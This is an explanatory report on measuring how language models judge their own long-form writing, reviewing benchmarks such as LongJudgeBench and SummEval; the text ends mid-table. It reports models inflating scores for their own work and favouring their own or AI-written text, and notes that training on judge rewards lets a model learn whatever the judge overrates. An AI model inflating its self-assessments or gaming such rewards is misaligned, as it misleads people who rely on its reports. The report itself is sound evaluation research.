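# Measuring how well language models judge their own long-form writing

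## What it means for a model to judge its own long text

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, write reports, summaries and essays, and people also ask them to grade such texts. Self-evaluation is a model's judgment of the quality of its own text. Suppose a model scores its own research report 9 out of 10, and an expert in the subject gives it a 6. The model may score every report that high, it may do so only with its own reports, or it may have missed a flaw that it would usually find. Each of these problems needs a different remedy, and a single report is not enough to distinguish them.

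*Agent Laboratory* (2025) describes a system in which several language-model agents plan a small machine-learning study, run it and write the paper. The system's built-in reviewer, also a language model, gave 15 of these papers an average of 6.1 out of 10 on the scale used by NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. Ten PhD students, who read three papers each, gave them an average of 3.8. Accepted NeurIPS papers average about 5.9, so the typical paper looks publishable by the reviewer's scores but not by the students'. In an earlier test on 500 submissions to another conference, the reviewer had been about as accurate as human reviewers (65% against 66%), but that did not guarantee that it would judge the system's own papers as people did.

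### What counts as self-evaluation

Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, deliberately use "self" to mean only that the same underlying model writes and grades the text, usually under different prompts. The term does not imply that the model has any notion of itself. Self-recognition is a model's ability to tell its own text from text by others. Self-preference is a tendency to favour its own text, which a model can have even if it cannot recognise that text as its own. This preference is a bias only where the quality of the text does not justify it.

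By that standard, a second copy of the model in a fresh conversation is still the same judge. *NORA* (2026) presents a research agent for spatial data science in which a separate agent, not the writer, reviews the draft. The reviewer is either a GPT model or a second Claude agent, and it cannot see the writer's reasoning. If the same Claude model fills both roles, the reviewer still has every preference that training gave the writer.

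In this field, a judge is any language model that scores or compares texts, whoever wrote them. Most research on judges concerns text by other models or by people. The closest published match to the 9-against-6 example comes from *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026), where Qwen3-Max gave 9.26 to a chemistry report of about 12,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) that human raters scored 5.87. A different system wrote the report, so this error doesn't show how Qwen3-Max judges its own work.

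Judging a long text also differs from checking an answer with a known solution. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on a Chinese model, separates easy-to-verify tasks, where a fixed rule or a test case can determine whether the output is right, from hard-to-verify ones. A model that rechecks its arithmetic is right or wrong about a fact, but the 9 it gives its own report can be right or wrong only by comparison with somebody's considered judgment of the report.

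### Ranking, level and even-handedness

Such considered judgments serve as a study's reference judgments, the standard for assessing the model's verdicts. They can be scores, rankings or preferences, and ideally come from qualified people. Researchers can use them to test three things. The first is ranking, or whether the model places its better texts above its worse ones. The second is level, or whether its scores match the human scores, so that a 6 from the model means the same as a 6 from an expert. The third is even-handedness, or whether the model scores its own text the same as equally good text by someone else.

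A model can pass one of these tests and fail another. Suppose a model and a rival each write four reports on the same topics, and experts score the four reports in each set 4, 5, 6 and 7. The table shows three ways the model might score the reports.

| | Its own reports | Rival's reports | Ranking of own reports | Level | Even-handedness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 4, 5, 6, 7 | 4, 5, 6, 7 | | | |
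| Lenient judge | 7, 8, 9, 10 | 7, 8, 9, 10 | pass | fail | pass |
| Partial judge | 7, 8, 9, 10 | 4, 5, 6, 7 | pass | fail on its own | fail |
| Flat judge | 6, 5, 5, 6 | 6, 5, 5, 6 | fail | pass on average | pass |

The lenient judge and the partial judge give identical scores to their own work, so a test needs other writers' text to tell them apart. The partial judge also gives its own worst report the same score as the rival's best, so it ranks the reports incorrectly when the two sets are combined. The flat judge's scores have the right average, 5.5, but no correlation with the experts' scores.

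Real judges show all of these faults, though rarely as clearly. Their rankings tend to be more reliable than their absolute scores. In *A Memorization Floor for LLM Refinement of Decompiled Code* (2026), a judge and one human rater ranked versions of computer code similarly (a rank correlation of 0.77, where 1 means the same order), but the judge reported a quality gap 2.8 times as large. This evidence is limited because it comes from code and a single human rater. *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Voice-Agent Evaluation* (2026) finds the same pattern in spoken assistants and cites a study of essay marking in which human and model raters agreed on order but not on scale.

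In *Agent Laboratory*, the reviewer ranked papers written with GPT-4o first (6.2), then o1-mini (6.0), then o1-preview (5.9), and the students ranked them in the reverse order. The reversal could be chance, since there were only five papers per model and the reviewer's averages were so close together. The 2.3-point gap between the reviewer's and the students' average scores is much harder to attribute to chance.

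A large enough error in the level of a judge's scores can also make it impossible to rank the texts. The judge in *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (2026) gave all the AI-written stories the same score on several qualities, even though different models had written them, so those scores could not be used to rank the stories.

The clearest example of models scoring at the right level without being even-handed comes from physics. In *AI's Capability in Assisting Scientific Research in Physics, Astrophysics, and Cosmology II*, Liu, Krishnaraj and colleagues (2026) had a human researcher and three models from mid-2025 each write a one-page proposal for each of eight projects. Four human reviewers and two newer models then scored all 32 proposals on a five-point scale without knowing who wrote them. The models' average scores for the human-written proposals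 were close to the human reviewers' average of 3.52, with 3.59 from Claude Opus 4.8 and 3.47 from ChatGPT Pro 5.5. The human reviewers also gave an average of 3.52 to the proposals by Sonnet 4, an older Claude model, but Opus 4.8 gave those an average of 4.25.

So this judge would have passed a test on human writing alone, even though it scores two equally good sets of proposals two-thirds of a point apart. A preference for its own model family does not explain the gap, because Opus 4.8 scored the ChatGPT and DeepSeek proposals even higher. It seems to favour AI-written text in general, or some quality that usually comes with it. This is not strictly self-evaluation, because the judges were newer models than the writers.

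Errors in opposite directions can also cancel out in an average. In *Consistently Good vs. Occasionally Great* (2026), models scored their own written feedback to students higher than human experts did, and teaching assistants' feedback lower, so the average across both kinds may look accurate. Models don't always overrate their own work, either. *Towards Multi-dimensional Evaluation of LLM Summarization across Domains and Languages* (2025) found that Llama-3.1-70B underrated its own summaries, though the comparison was with other model judges, not people.

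### Why a long text is harder to judge

A short factual answer is judged mainly on correctness. Chen and colleagues point out that a long document must also be judged on overall organisation, consistency between sections, and coverage and depth over several subtopics. Coverage can mislead, as their chemistry report shows. The user wanted to know how to simulate an electric field around a catalyst when the orientation of the molecule was uncertain. A judge that counts topics would call the report thorough because it covered the software's commands and other general topics at length, but it spent only a few sentences on the orientation problem.

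Checking a long text for consistency takes more than reading each section well. For one *NORA* manuscript, on estimating the height of ground floors from street-view photographs, the agent took its list of buildings from OpenStreetMap and did not notice that the map was materially incomplete for that town. The omission affected every later statistic. Three language models rated the manuscript's rigour 8.0 out of 10 on average, and six experts rated it 4.7, though the scores alone do not show which flaws each expert had in mind. Across all three manuscripts in the study, the models and experts nearly agreed on code quality.

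The experts did not agree with one another either. Their scores for the rigour of that one manuscript ranged from 1 to 8. Disagreement among people sets a human agreement ceiling, the highest agreement to expect from a judge, and it can be low for long texts. This is partly because a report has many qualities. In *Self-Evolving Deep Research via Joint Generation and Evaluation*, Zhu, Cai and colleagues (2026) list factual support, coverage of the evidence, citations, handling of contradictions, honesty about uncertainty and coherence. They note that the right mix depends on the question. Two reports can therefore be good in different ways, and a single overall score doesn't show how each quality was weighted, which may differ between the judge and the expert.

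"Long-form" is a loose label. Mei, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Illusions of the Gold Standard*, define long-form generation as free-form text other than translation and code, and their search for papers on it began with words such as "summarize" and "dialogue". A hundred-word news summary can therefore qualify, and so can the scientific surveys that Chen and colleagues used, which average nearly 29,000 tokens. Texts in the older judge benchmarks that Chen and colleagues list average between 94 and 446 tokens, depending on the benchmark. This report uses "long-form" to mean free-form writing, from a paragraph to many pages, with no single correct answer. Results for texts at one end of that range are weak evidence about texts at the other.

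### What depends on the scores

Developers use self-scores to make decisions, and the information they need from a score depends on the decision. Picking the best of several drafts requires only a ranking, while deciding whether to revise a draft also depends on how high its score is. In *Agent Laboratory*, three reviewer agents score the finished report, and another agent uses their scores to decide whether to stop or go back to planning, experiments or interpretation. By default, *NORA* accepts a manuscript only if its weighted average score exceeds 7.5 out of 10 and no criterion falls below a set minimum. Otherwise the work stops, and a researcher can step in, change the threshold or continue anyway.

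That hand-over to a person depends on how high the internal reviewer's scores run. Over *NORA*'s three manuscripts, the outside model judges averaged 7.73 and the experts 6.01. If the internal reviewer scores as high as those judges, the 7.5 threshold lets through work that the experts would have held back. The gap was smaller in *Deep Research with Open-Domain Evaluation and Multi-Stage Guardrails for Safety* (2025), where a judge gave research reports an average of 4.48 out of 5 and computer-science PhD students gave 4.04.

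Self-scores are also used as a training reward, the number that a model learns to increase. For hard-to-verify tasks, the model being trained in *DeepSeek-V4* scores its own answers against written criteria. It learns to answer and to judge at the same time, using a small set of human annotations. Zhu and colleagues do something similar for research reports. Their method compares the rewards of several reports on the same question, so inflation that is equal across the group cancels out. But if the judge ranks the reports wrongly, the model learns to produce whatever the judge overrates, and if every report gets the same score, the model learns nothing from them.

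Zhu and colleagues reward their model's judging separately, based on how far the conclusions of several reports agree when the model writes them under the same criteria. They say this measures stability, not correctness.

### How a measurement proceeds

Pointwise judging scores one text alone, pairwise judging chooses between two, and listwise judging ranks several. The format limits what a study can find out, since a pairwise choice doesn't show how good the judge thinks either text is. The format may also affect how well the judge does. In *MaRGen* (2025), a system that writes market reports, scores for one report at a time clustered between 6.5 and 8.25, while scores from pairwise comparisons correlated well with those of two human reviewers on 20 reports.

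A rubric is a written list of criteria that people or models use to score a text, often as separate yes-or-no checks. Liu and colleagues used a rubric with four criteria, each with a description for every score. For feasibility, a proposal earned a 5 if its timeline was realistic and it dealt clearly with the risks, and a 1 if the timeline was unworkable or missing.

Testing a judge against reference judgments is called meta-evaluation, and the result depends heavily on whose judgments they are. Narayanan (2026), in *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, compared one judge's scores with expert and crowd-worker ratings of the same 1,600 summaries. The correlations were between 0.43 and 0.61 with the experts and between 0.03 and 0.07 with the crowd workers. A second model's judgments can't replace human ones, since the scores of the two small judges in *When Consistency Does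 Not Mean Reliability* (2026) correlated 0.53 with each other but only 0.28 and 0.34 with human ratings.

A full measurement of self-evaluation then goes roughly in this order:

1. Choose the writing task and the length, and state the length in words or tokens.
2. Have the model write several texts for each prompt, and collect texts by other models and by people for the same prompts. The model's own texts must differ in quality, or there is no ranking to test.
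3. Write the rubric, and give the same one to the people and to the model.
4. Collect reference judgments from qualified people who do not know who wrote what. At least two should read each text, because their disagreement sets the ceiling.
5. Ask the model for its verdicts in a fresh conversation, with the writers' names removed. In pairwise judging, show each pair in both orders, since many judges change their choice when the order changes.
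6. Compare the model's verdicts on its own texts with the reference judgments, once for ranking and once for level. (Calibration is the usual word for how closely scores, or stated confidence, match what people or later results bear out.)
7. Take texts that people rated as equal, some by the model and some by others, and see whether the model rates them as equal too. Any difference that remains is a candidate for self-preference bias, once other explanations, such as a liking for AI-written text in general, have been ruled out.

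## Choosing the writing task and the benchmark

None of the main benchmarks for judging long text measures self-evaluation directly, so a researcher has to adapt one of them or start from a new writing task. This choice limits what the results can show.

### What a test task needs

The texts must come from the model under test. Human scores apply to particular texts rather than to prompts, so a benchmark's stored scores can't show how well a new model judges its own writing. Testing a new model requires generating new texts with it and collecting human scores for them.

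Those texts also have to differ in quality. If a model's twenty reports are all about equally good, the human ranking of them is mostly noise, and even an excellent judge will seem to disagree with it. In *SurGE* (2025), a benchmark of scientific surveys, for example, doctoral researchers ranked four surveys on each topic, three written by machines and one by people. GPT-4o's content scores had a rank correlation of 0.80 with the experts' ranking of all four, but only 0.59 without the human-written survey, which was usually far better than the others. Hwang, Naik and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation*, found a similar effect with "deep research" systems, which search for sources and write a long cited report. Agreement was much higher among three systems of clearly different quality than among all six in the study.

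In a self-evaluation test, the spread in quality has to come from a single model. It would help to vary the prompts as Chen and colleagues did for one dataset. They wrote four versions of every prompt: a clear one, a weakened one, a vague one, and one with appeals to authority and hidden logical flaws. However, flaws provoked by a bad prompt may be easier to spot than those a model makes with a good one.

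The task should also leave room for better text than current models write. Otherwise people give nearly everything top marks, and an inflated self-score looks accurate. But raters must also be able to see the differences between texts, and the two requirements can conflict. Fan, Ling and colleagues (2026) generated the model answers for *LFQA-E*, a benchmark of long answers, with Llama-3-8B and GPT-3.5-turbo, two weak older models, because annotators would have struggled to tell stronger models' answers apart. That kept the labels affordable, but the answers are a poor guide to how a current model writes.

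The writing task must be one that qualified people are available to judge, and how qualified they are may change the result. Hwang and colleagues had experts compare reports on questions near their field, and on questions the experts had written about topics they knew intimately. The judge, Gemini-2.5-Flash, agreed with 65.0% of the experts' overall preferences on the questions near their field and 57.3% on the questions they had written. With only 60 and 75 pairs, the gap could easily be chance. If it is real, a model judge can appear more accurate when the human raters it is compared with know less about the topic.

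It helps to choose a task where people can state what makes a text good, as physicians did for HealthBench, a set of health conversations. In the near-field part of the same study, the judge's coverage scores matched the experts' overall preferences in only 25.0% of pairs, but matched the experts' own ratings of coverage in 58.3%. Much of the apparent disagreement therefore came from comparing coverage scores with overall preferences.

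Finally, the texts should be as long as those the model will write in practice, since contradictions between sections and gaps in coverage rarely arise in a single paragraph. The lengths of competing texts also matter. *An Empirical Study of Evaluating Long-form Question Answering* (2025) collected 5,236 long answers, of which people rated 2,079, and found that the style and length of an answer and the type of question all bias automatic scores.

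### LongJudgeBench

LongJudgeBench, which Chen and colleagues released in June 2026, is the broadest test of judges on long text. It has 1,944 judging instances in six datasets, and its texts average about 9,250 tokens, compared with roughly 100 to 450 in older judge benchmarks. All the reference judgments come from people.

Five of the six datasets already existed: SurGE; WritingPreferenceBench, a set of creative texts from *Beyond Correctness* (Ying, Li and colleagues, 2025); a set of worked answers to reasoning problems from *VerifyBench* (2025); DeepResearch Bench, a set of research reports; and MA, a set of medical reviews that pool the results of clinical studies. Chen and colleagues made the sixth, RealDeepResearch, themselves.

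| Dataset | Texts | Mean tokens | Judge's task | Human raters | Mean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepResearch Bench | 200 research reports | 18,013 | score one | three experts per report | 0.646 |
| RealDeepResearch | 640 research reports | 10,131 | score one | two per report, a third if they differ widely | 0.446 |
| SurGE | 164 scientific surveys | 28,758 | rank four | two doctoral researchers per topic | 0.565 structure, 0.538 content |
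| WritingPreferenceBench | 263 pairs of creative texts | 3,509 | choose one of two | three trained annotators, at least two agreeing | 0.578 |
| VerifyBench | 316 worked answers | 3,053 | mark right or wrong | at least two per answer | 0.674 |
| MA | 90 pairs of medical reviews | 4,764 | choose one of two | eight graduate students per pair | 0.498 |

Chen and colleagues tested seven models as judges, one of them both with and without its "thinking" mode. Each judge worked under four conditions: with a bare prompt, with a rubric, with reference material such as a correct answer or an expert's report, and with both a rubric and reference material. The last column averages over all 32 configurations, except for WritingPreferenceBench, which has no reference material and so has only 16. The SurGE averages are calculated from the published results. Accuracy is the share of verdicts that match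 the human ones. Where judges scored reports one at a time, the researchers compared the scores of each pair of reports on the same task to get a preference.

The best configuration, Qwen3-Max with reference material, reached 0.674. The mean over all 32 was 0.564, and only 12 exceeded 0.60.

Even 0.674 is too optimistic for self-evaluation, because a model judging its own open-ended report has no answer key. Reference material raised the mean from 0.533 to 0.587, but most of that gain came from VerifyBench, where the reference is the correct answer and accuracy rose from 0.549 to 0.817. On the other datasets with references, the published figures average 0.522 without them and 0.541 with them. The best result without references, 0.616 (Qwen3-Max with a rubric), is a fairer figure for self-evaluation.

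Rubrics had mixed effects. They raised accuracy from 0.548 to 0.708 on DeepResearch Bench and from 0.418 to 0.479 on RealDeepResearch. But they lowered it from 0.581 to 0.494 on the content of SurGE surveys, and from 0.516 to 0.476 on medical reviews. Rubrics may have helped on DeepResearch Bench because its experts had scored reports on four named qualities, so the judge could learn from a rubric what the experts had been looking for. Giving a judge both a rubric and references worked slightly worse on average (0.579) than references alone.

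### Is 0.5 the right baseline?

Chen and colleagues describe the overall mean of 0.564 as only slightly above a random baseline of 0.5. That baseline is right for choosing between two texts at random, but it doesn't fit most of the benchmark.

Ties are a problem because a verdict counts as correct only if it matches the human verdict exactly. If people preferred one report and the judge gave both the same score, the judge is wrong. When people never tie, a judge that picks whole-number scores from 0 to 10 with equal probability will tie one time in eleven and have an expected accuracy of about 0.45. If it picks only from 7, 8 and 9, again with equal probability, its expected accuracy falls to 0.33. The human scores are averages of several weighted ratings and seldom come out equal, so a tie from the judge is rarely correct. Verdicts that failed because the text was too long for the model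 or the model refused to score it also count as wrong.

This is why the 0.446 on RealDeepResearch doesn't mean judges did worse than guessing. All 32 configurations had a positive rank correlation with the human scores on that benchmark, between 0.18 and 0.38. GPT-4o-mini with a bare prompt had an accuracy of only 0.383 on DeepResearch Bench, yet its scores had a correlation of 0.28 with the experts'.

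On VerifyBench the baseline is wrong in the other direction. LongJudgeBench takes its sample from the harder part of that dataset, where 709 of 1,000 answers are wrong, so a judge that called every answer wrong would score 0.71. If the sample has a similar mix, judges with a bare prompt did worse than that, at 0.549. The dataset is also difficult by design, since it includes only answers on which five strong models split three to two. One of the five was Qwen3-32B, which is also a LongJudgeBench judge.

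An average over all six datasets therefore has no single chance level. A self-evaluation study should work out its own chance level, for instance by shuffling the judge's scores among the texts and recomputing the accuracy. It should also report a rank correlation, because the choice of measure can change which configuration comes out best. The much smaller Qwen3-32B, with a rubric and without thinking, is the best LongJudgeBench configuration by rank correlation, which covers only SurGE and the two sets of research reports.

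### Order, length and surface coverage

Chen and colleagues showed the judge each pair of texts in both orders. An unreliable judge will sometimes choose the same position both times, contradicting itself by preferring a different text each time. On the creative texts, this happened in 10.6% of pairs for Kimi-K2.6 and 78.7% for GPT-4o-mini.

Accuracy alone doesn't show this, because a pair on which the model contradicts itself counts as half right. DeepSeek-V4-Flash contradicted itself on 62.0% of the creative pairs, and its accuracy was 58.4%. If none of its verdicts were ties or failures, it must have been right on about 72% of the pairs where it was consistent. The same calculation gives only 55% for GPT-4o-mini. A study of self-evaluation would therefore benefit from reporting the consistent pairs separately.

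The effect of length on judges' accuracy depended on the dataset. Chen and colleagues sorted each dataset into four groups by length and tested four strong judges with bare prompts. Accuracy generally fell as texts got longer on RealDeepResearch, SurGE and VerifyBench. On DeepResearch Bench it peaked in the second-shortest group, and some judges did better on longer creative writing. The medical reviews showed no clear pattern.

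Even where accuracy fell, length may not be the cause. In SurGE, the shortest pairs include surveys by a simple system whose output averages about 2,200 tokens, while the longest pairs consist of two machine-written surveys of more than 42,000 tokens each. The longest pairs may be hard to rank because the two surveys are similar in quality. To isolate the effect of length, a study would need longer and shorter versions of the same text with the same flaws.

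Chen and colleagues describe two cases in detail. One is the chemistry report that Qwen3-Max scored 9.26 and people scored 5.87. In the other, the user asked how to implement Streamable HTTP, a method of sending data that Anthropic had recently released. The report, about 14,000 tokens long, mostly described a different Anthropic streaming feature. Qwen3-Max treated the two as the same and gave the report 8.85, while people gave it 5.37. This kind of error is especially worrying in self-evaluation, because a model that confuses two concepts when it writes will probably confuse them again when it judges.

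### Did any of the judges write the texts?

LongJudgeBench tests judges in general, not specifically on their own writing. Its Appendix C, which describes where the texts came from, lists none of the seven judge models as a writer. Commercial systems from OpenAI, Google, xAI, Perplexity and Mita wrote the research reports. The machine-written surveys in SurGE's human evaluation were generated with Qwen2.5-14B, an older relative of the Qwen judges.

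The appendix doesn't fully settle the matter. For the creative texts, it gives only the families of some of the 20 or more writers, including GPT and DeepSeek, and it doesn't name the models behind the VerifyBench answers. It also lists GPT-5 and GLM-5, close relatives of the judges GPT-5.2 and GLM-5.1, among the writers of medical reviews. But every pair that people compared came from two GPT-5 systems, so a preference for GPT-5's writing wouldn't favor either side, and these pairs can't show whether GPT-5.2 has one. Chen and colleagues also don't report results by writer, so the paper would provide no self-evaluation score even if some judges were also writers.

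### Turning a benchmark into a self-evaluation test

A study can reuse the prompts, rubrics and rater instructions from a benchmark like this, but it needs new texts and scores. The model under test and at least one other model write texts for the same prompts, and then people and the model under test judge those texts.

A few dozen of the benchmark's old texts are worth mixing in with the new ones. If the new raters score the old texts about as the original raters did, the new results can be compared with published ones. If they don't, the new raters are using the scale differently, and without this check the difference would look like an error by the model.

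The main cost is paying people to read the reports. The experts in Hwang and colleagues' study took 45 to 50 minutes to read and rank three reports, at about $31 an hour. Suppose the model under test writes four reports for each of 40 prompts, other writers supply another 160, and two people read each of the 320 reports. At the same pace, this would take about 170 hours and cost about $5,200. The time per report nearly doubled when the experts also had to judge coverage, relevance and citations separately.

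The dataset also determines which errors the test can catch. The raters of RealDeepResearch scored logical structure, presentation and bias, and did not check every fact, so a test with those instructions would miss a model that overlooks its own factual errors. DeepResearch Bench is a better starting point for research reports, since its experts also scored comprehensiveness and insight. A model newer than a published benchmark may also have seen it in training. To reduce that risk, Fan and colleagues used forum questions from the previous six months and exam papers that had never been online.

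### Other benchmarks

*LFQA-E*, by Fan and colleagues, is useful for answers of a few paragraphs. It has 1,618 questions and 7,323 comparisons, with average answer lengths of 245 in English and 308 in Chinese (its table gives no unit). It builds on *A Critical Evaluation of Evaluations for Long-form Question Answering*, for which Xu, Song and colleagues (2023) hired experts in seven fields to compare answers and found that no automatic metric predicted their preferences. *LFQA-E* adds reference answers and lets annotators declare a tie. Three people with doctorates matched its labels 79.9% of the time, while the best model judge in the main test, o1-mini, matched them 60.9% of the time and GPT-5 later matched them 62.5% of the time. Ties again explain part of the gap, because even the best judge agreed at most 14.6% of the time when annotators had declared a tie.

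That 19-point gap is the strongest evidence here that model judges fall short of people on long answers, because both worked from the same reference answers. It doesn't measure self-evaluation, since neither of the two models that wrote answers was a judge. Fan and colleagues also had GPT-4o, one of the judges, clean up and paraphrase the human answers, so this is a poor dataset for testing whether GPT-4o favours its own style.

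WritingPreferenceBench comes closer to self-evaluation. It has 1,800 pairs of texts that 11 trained annotators had scored for creative quality, after a filter removed texts with factual or grammatical errors. Fourteen language-model judges averaged 53.9% accuracy, which Ying and colleagues call indistinguishable from chance. But individual judges ranged from 42.0% to 68.7%, and the top score is far above chance given the 1,200 English pairs.

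The top two judges in English, Doubao-1.5-Pro (68.7%) and Gemini-2.5-Pro (65.7%), had also written texts for the benchmark. If people often preferred those texts, the two models could have scored highly just by favouring their own writing. Good judgement of writing would explain their scores equally well. Splitting the existing results by writer would help to separate these explanations without any new human ratings.

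Length is another possible explanation. In English, the preferred texts average 1,450 words and the rejected ones 840, although Ying and colleagues describe the pairs as matched for length. A judge biased toward longer texts would probably score higher as a result.

*Long-form RewardBench* (Huang, He and colleagues, 2026) covers question answering, chat, writing and mathematical reasoning. Preferred texts average 3,208 tokens and rejected ones 2,741. Its weakness is that the labels come from language models, except in mathematics, where a rule checks the answer. GPT-4o wrote the criteria and scored the texts, and Gemini-2.5-Pro confirmed the preferences, so a high score on the other tasks means agreement with those two models. GPT-4o also wrote some of the texts and was tested as a judge, so any favouritism in its labels would count as accuracy. Even so, when picking the best of four texts,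 it chose the one its own scores had favoured only 47% to 60% of the time, depending on the type of text (guessing would give 25%).

The same problem affects rankings of research systems. In *DeepResearchEval* (2026), Gemini-2.5-Pro set the criteria and scored reports by nine commercial systems. It gave Google's system, which runs on Gemini-2.5-Pro, an average of 8.51 out of 10, and the runner-up 7.53. Google's reports may well have been the best, but only human scores for the same reports could show whether they deserved a lead of that size.

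Hwang and colleagues offer the best guide to interpreting a judge's agreement with people. They collected 600 pairwise comparisons on ScholarQA-CS2, a benchmark of cited reports on computer-science questions, with two experts for each. The experts agreed with each other on 55.0% of pairs, and the judge's scores agreed with the experts on 51.6%. The judge looks nearly as good as a person when compared with the experts' own agreement, although it would look useless if compared with 100%. On pairs where the experts agreed, it matched them 62.4% of the time.

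These figures depend heavily on how a study counts ties. Hwang and colleagues counted a tie against a preference as a disagreement, and they report that the experts' agreement rises to 82.9% if such cases earn half credit. That figure can't be quite right, since half credit for every disagreement would give only 77.5%, but half credit clearly raises agreement. ResearchQA, another benchmark, reports that experts agreed with each other 84% of the time and with the judge 75%. Differences between the benchmarks may reflect the rules for ties and the choice of systems as much as the quality of the judge.

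The judge was also better at ranking whole systems (a rank correlation of 0.40) than individual reports (0.25). Ranking systems is enough for a developer choosing between two models, but a model that has to pick the best of its own drafts must rank individual texts. A self-evaluation study should therefore report agreement at that level.

| Benchmark | Task | Typical length | Source of labels | Can self-evaluation be read off? |
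|---|---|---|---|---|
| LongJudgeBench | research reports, surveys, creative writing, medical reviews, worked answers | 9,250 tokens | people | no: no judge is a named writer |
| *LFQA-E* | answers to exam and forum questions | 245 (English), 308 (Chinese), no unit given | people | no: the writers are not judges |
| WritingPreferenceBench | creative and practical writing | 840 to 1,450 words in English | people | not yet: results need splitting by writer |
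| *Long-form RewardBench* | answers, chat, writing, mathematics | 2,700 to 3,200 tokens | mostly GPT-4o and Gemini-2.5-Pro | no: human labels are missing |
| ScholarQA-CS2 | cited computer-science reports | about 16 minutes' reading | people | no: it compares research systems |

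## What summarisation can and cannot show

Researchers test model judges on summaries more often than on any other kind of text, mostly because summaries are easy to collect and check. News articles are plentiful, and many come with human-written summaries. CNN/DailyMail, a standard source, pairs each article with bullet points. A rater can read an article and its summary in a few minutes, and can check every claim in the summary against the article. Panickssery and colleagues tested self-recognition on news summaries, and early experiments in 2022 with models that criticised their own writing also used summaries. *LLM-ReSum* (2026) notes that research on model judges of summaries still deals mostly with news.

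Each of these conveniences also limits what the results can show about a model that judges its own reports, essays or stories.

### SummEval and its age

The best-known set of ratings comes from *SummEval* (Fabbri, Kryściński and colleagues, 2020). It covers 1,600 summaries, produced by 16 systems for each of 100 CNN/DailyMail articles. Three experts and five crowd workers rated every summary from 1 to 5 on four criteria. These were coherence (whether the sentences build into an organised whole), consistency (whether the article supports every statement), fluency (the quality of individual sentences) and relevance (the choice of content).

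Anyone can compare a new model judge's scores with SummEval's human ratings without hiring raters. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) calls SummEval a key reference for validating model judges, but found that papers often change its original definitions and scales. *Beyond Consensus* (August 2026) still used 700 of the summaries to test judges such as Qwen3.5-27B.

The expert ratings are less independent than they look. The experts initially agreed with each other less than the crowd workers did, with a Krippendorff's alpha (where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance) of 0.41 against the crowd's 0.49. Fabbri and colleagues then had the experts recheck scores that were more than two points apart while seeing each other's scores, and alpha rose to 0.71. The experts' average scores had almost no correlation with the crowd's, which is why Narayanan's judge could agree fairly well with one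 group and hardly at all with the other.

The bigger problem is the age of the 16 systems, which date from 2017 to 2019. The closest to a modern chatbot is GPT-2, whose summaries averaged 3.40 for consistency. Many of the errors are crude. One summary, about a palace guard who slipped on a manhole cover, contains the phrase "caught on camera camera camera", and the experts gave it 1.7 for fluency. Current models rarely repeat words like this, so catching such errors does little to show that a judge can assess their writing.

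The systems also differed far more in quality than current models do, with average coherence ranging from 2.28 to 4.18. When *References Matter* (2025) collected ratings on the same four criteria for four language models from 2024, average coherence ranged only from 4.42 to 4.75. The two ranges aren't strictly comparable because the articles and raters were different. Still, a judge that can tell a 2.3 from a 4.2 may well be unable to tell a 4.4 from a 4.7, and a model choosing among its own drafts usually has to compare texts that are close in quality.

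*References Matter* has some direct evidence that agreement drops on newer text. Automatic metrics, which compare a summary with human-written ones, correlated less well with people's ratings of summaries by the 2024 models than with the SummEval ratings. But these metrics are not model judges. The newer texts also covered 12 genres instead of only news, so the age of the systems may not be the reason for the drop.

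Even the old systems left a judge little to distinguish on consistency, where all but three averaged above 4.6, and fluency, where all but four averaged above 4.7. When scores vary this little, a judge's agreement with experts can be worse than chance. *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report* (Haldar, Cho and colleagues, 2026) reports such a result for Gemma 3 and Qwen 3.5, two open models with 27 billion parameters each. Their alpha with the experts was between 0.48 and 0.64 for coherence, consistency and relevance, but for fluency it was −0.42 for Gemma and −0.11 for Qwen.

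The disagreement over fluency probably comes from formatting. SummEval's summaries are all in lower case, and under the rubric a fluent summary has no formatting problems. Alpha counts differences in level as disagreement, so if experts give nearly every summary a 5 and a judge takes a point off all of them for missing capitals, alpha falls below zero even if the judge ranks the summaries well. Haldar and colleagues also trained simple classifiers on the two models' internal activations during judging. These predicted the experts' fluency ratings with an alpha of 0.42 to 0.60, which shows that the activations contained information about fluency that the models' scores didn't reflect.

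For self-evaluation there is a more basic objection, which is that no current model wrote any of the 1,600 summaries.

### Short texts, with the answer at hand

SummEval's texts are also very short. Its longest summary is 133 words and its longest article is 540, according to Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026) in *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment*. The human-written summaries in *References Matter* average between 12 and 52 tokens, depending on the dataset. Other studies limit their summaries to about 100 words. Texts this short can contain false statements or clumsy sentences, but they leave little room for the faults of structure and coverage that matter in a report.

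The source text makes the task easier in another way. Across the systems in SummEval, the length of copied passages had a rank correlation of 0.65 with the experts' consistency ratings, higher than for all but two of the automatic metrics. Copied sentences can hardly contradict the article they come from, so a judge could rank these systems well on consistency by noticing overlap, without understanding much of either text.

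Schmidtová, Dušek and Mahamood (2025), in *Real-World Summarization*, found something similar in one-sentence hotel advertisements that a language model had written from longer descriptions. The share of words an advertisement had in common with its description correlated 0.63 with people's judgments of whether it contained an error. Only one of the more elaborate methods they report did better, at 0.67.

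A short story has no source text, so it can't be judged by overlap with one. A research report does have sources, but there may be dozens, they may conflict, and the writer may have chosen the wrong ones. A judge that checks the report against them will miss an important source that the writer never found. This is consistent with the LongJudgeBench results, in which reference material gave judges a large gain only on reasoning problems, where it contained the correct answer.

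### Is the human summary better?

A judge that prefers a model's summary to the human-written one may be right, at least on CNN/DailyMail. Many studies treat the human-written summary as the standard, which makes such a judge look biased. But when Fabbri and colleagues had experts rate the human-written summaries that came with the articles, they averaged 3.26 for coherence and 3.77 for relevance, while a baseline that copies the first three sentences of the article got 4.16 and 4.14. Many of the human-written summaries were bullet points run together into a paragraph, and some contained hyperlinks or teasers for other stories.

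Even in studies with better human summaries, it is still unclear whether people or models summarise better, and two recent results appear to contradict each other. *References Matter* reports that model summaries typically outscored human ones. Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues (2026), in *Summarization is Not Dead Yet*, found that people ranked the human summary above the model's in 66% to 90% of comparisons, depending on the model.

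| | *References Matter* | *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* |
|---|---|---|
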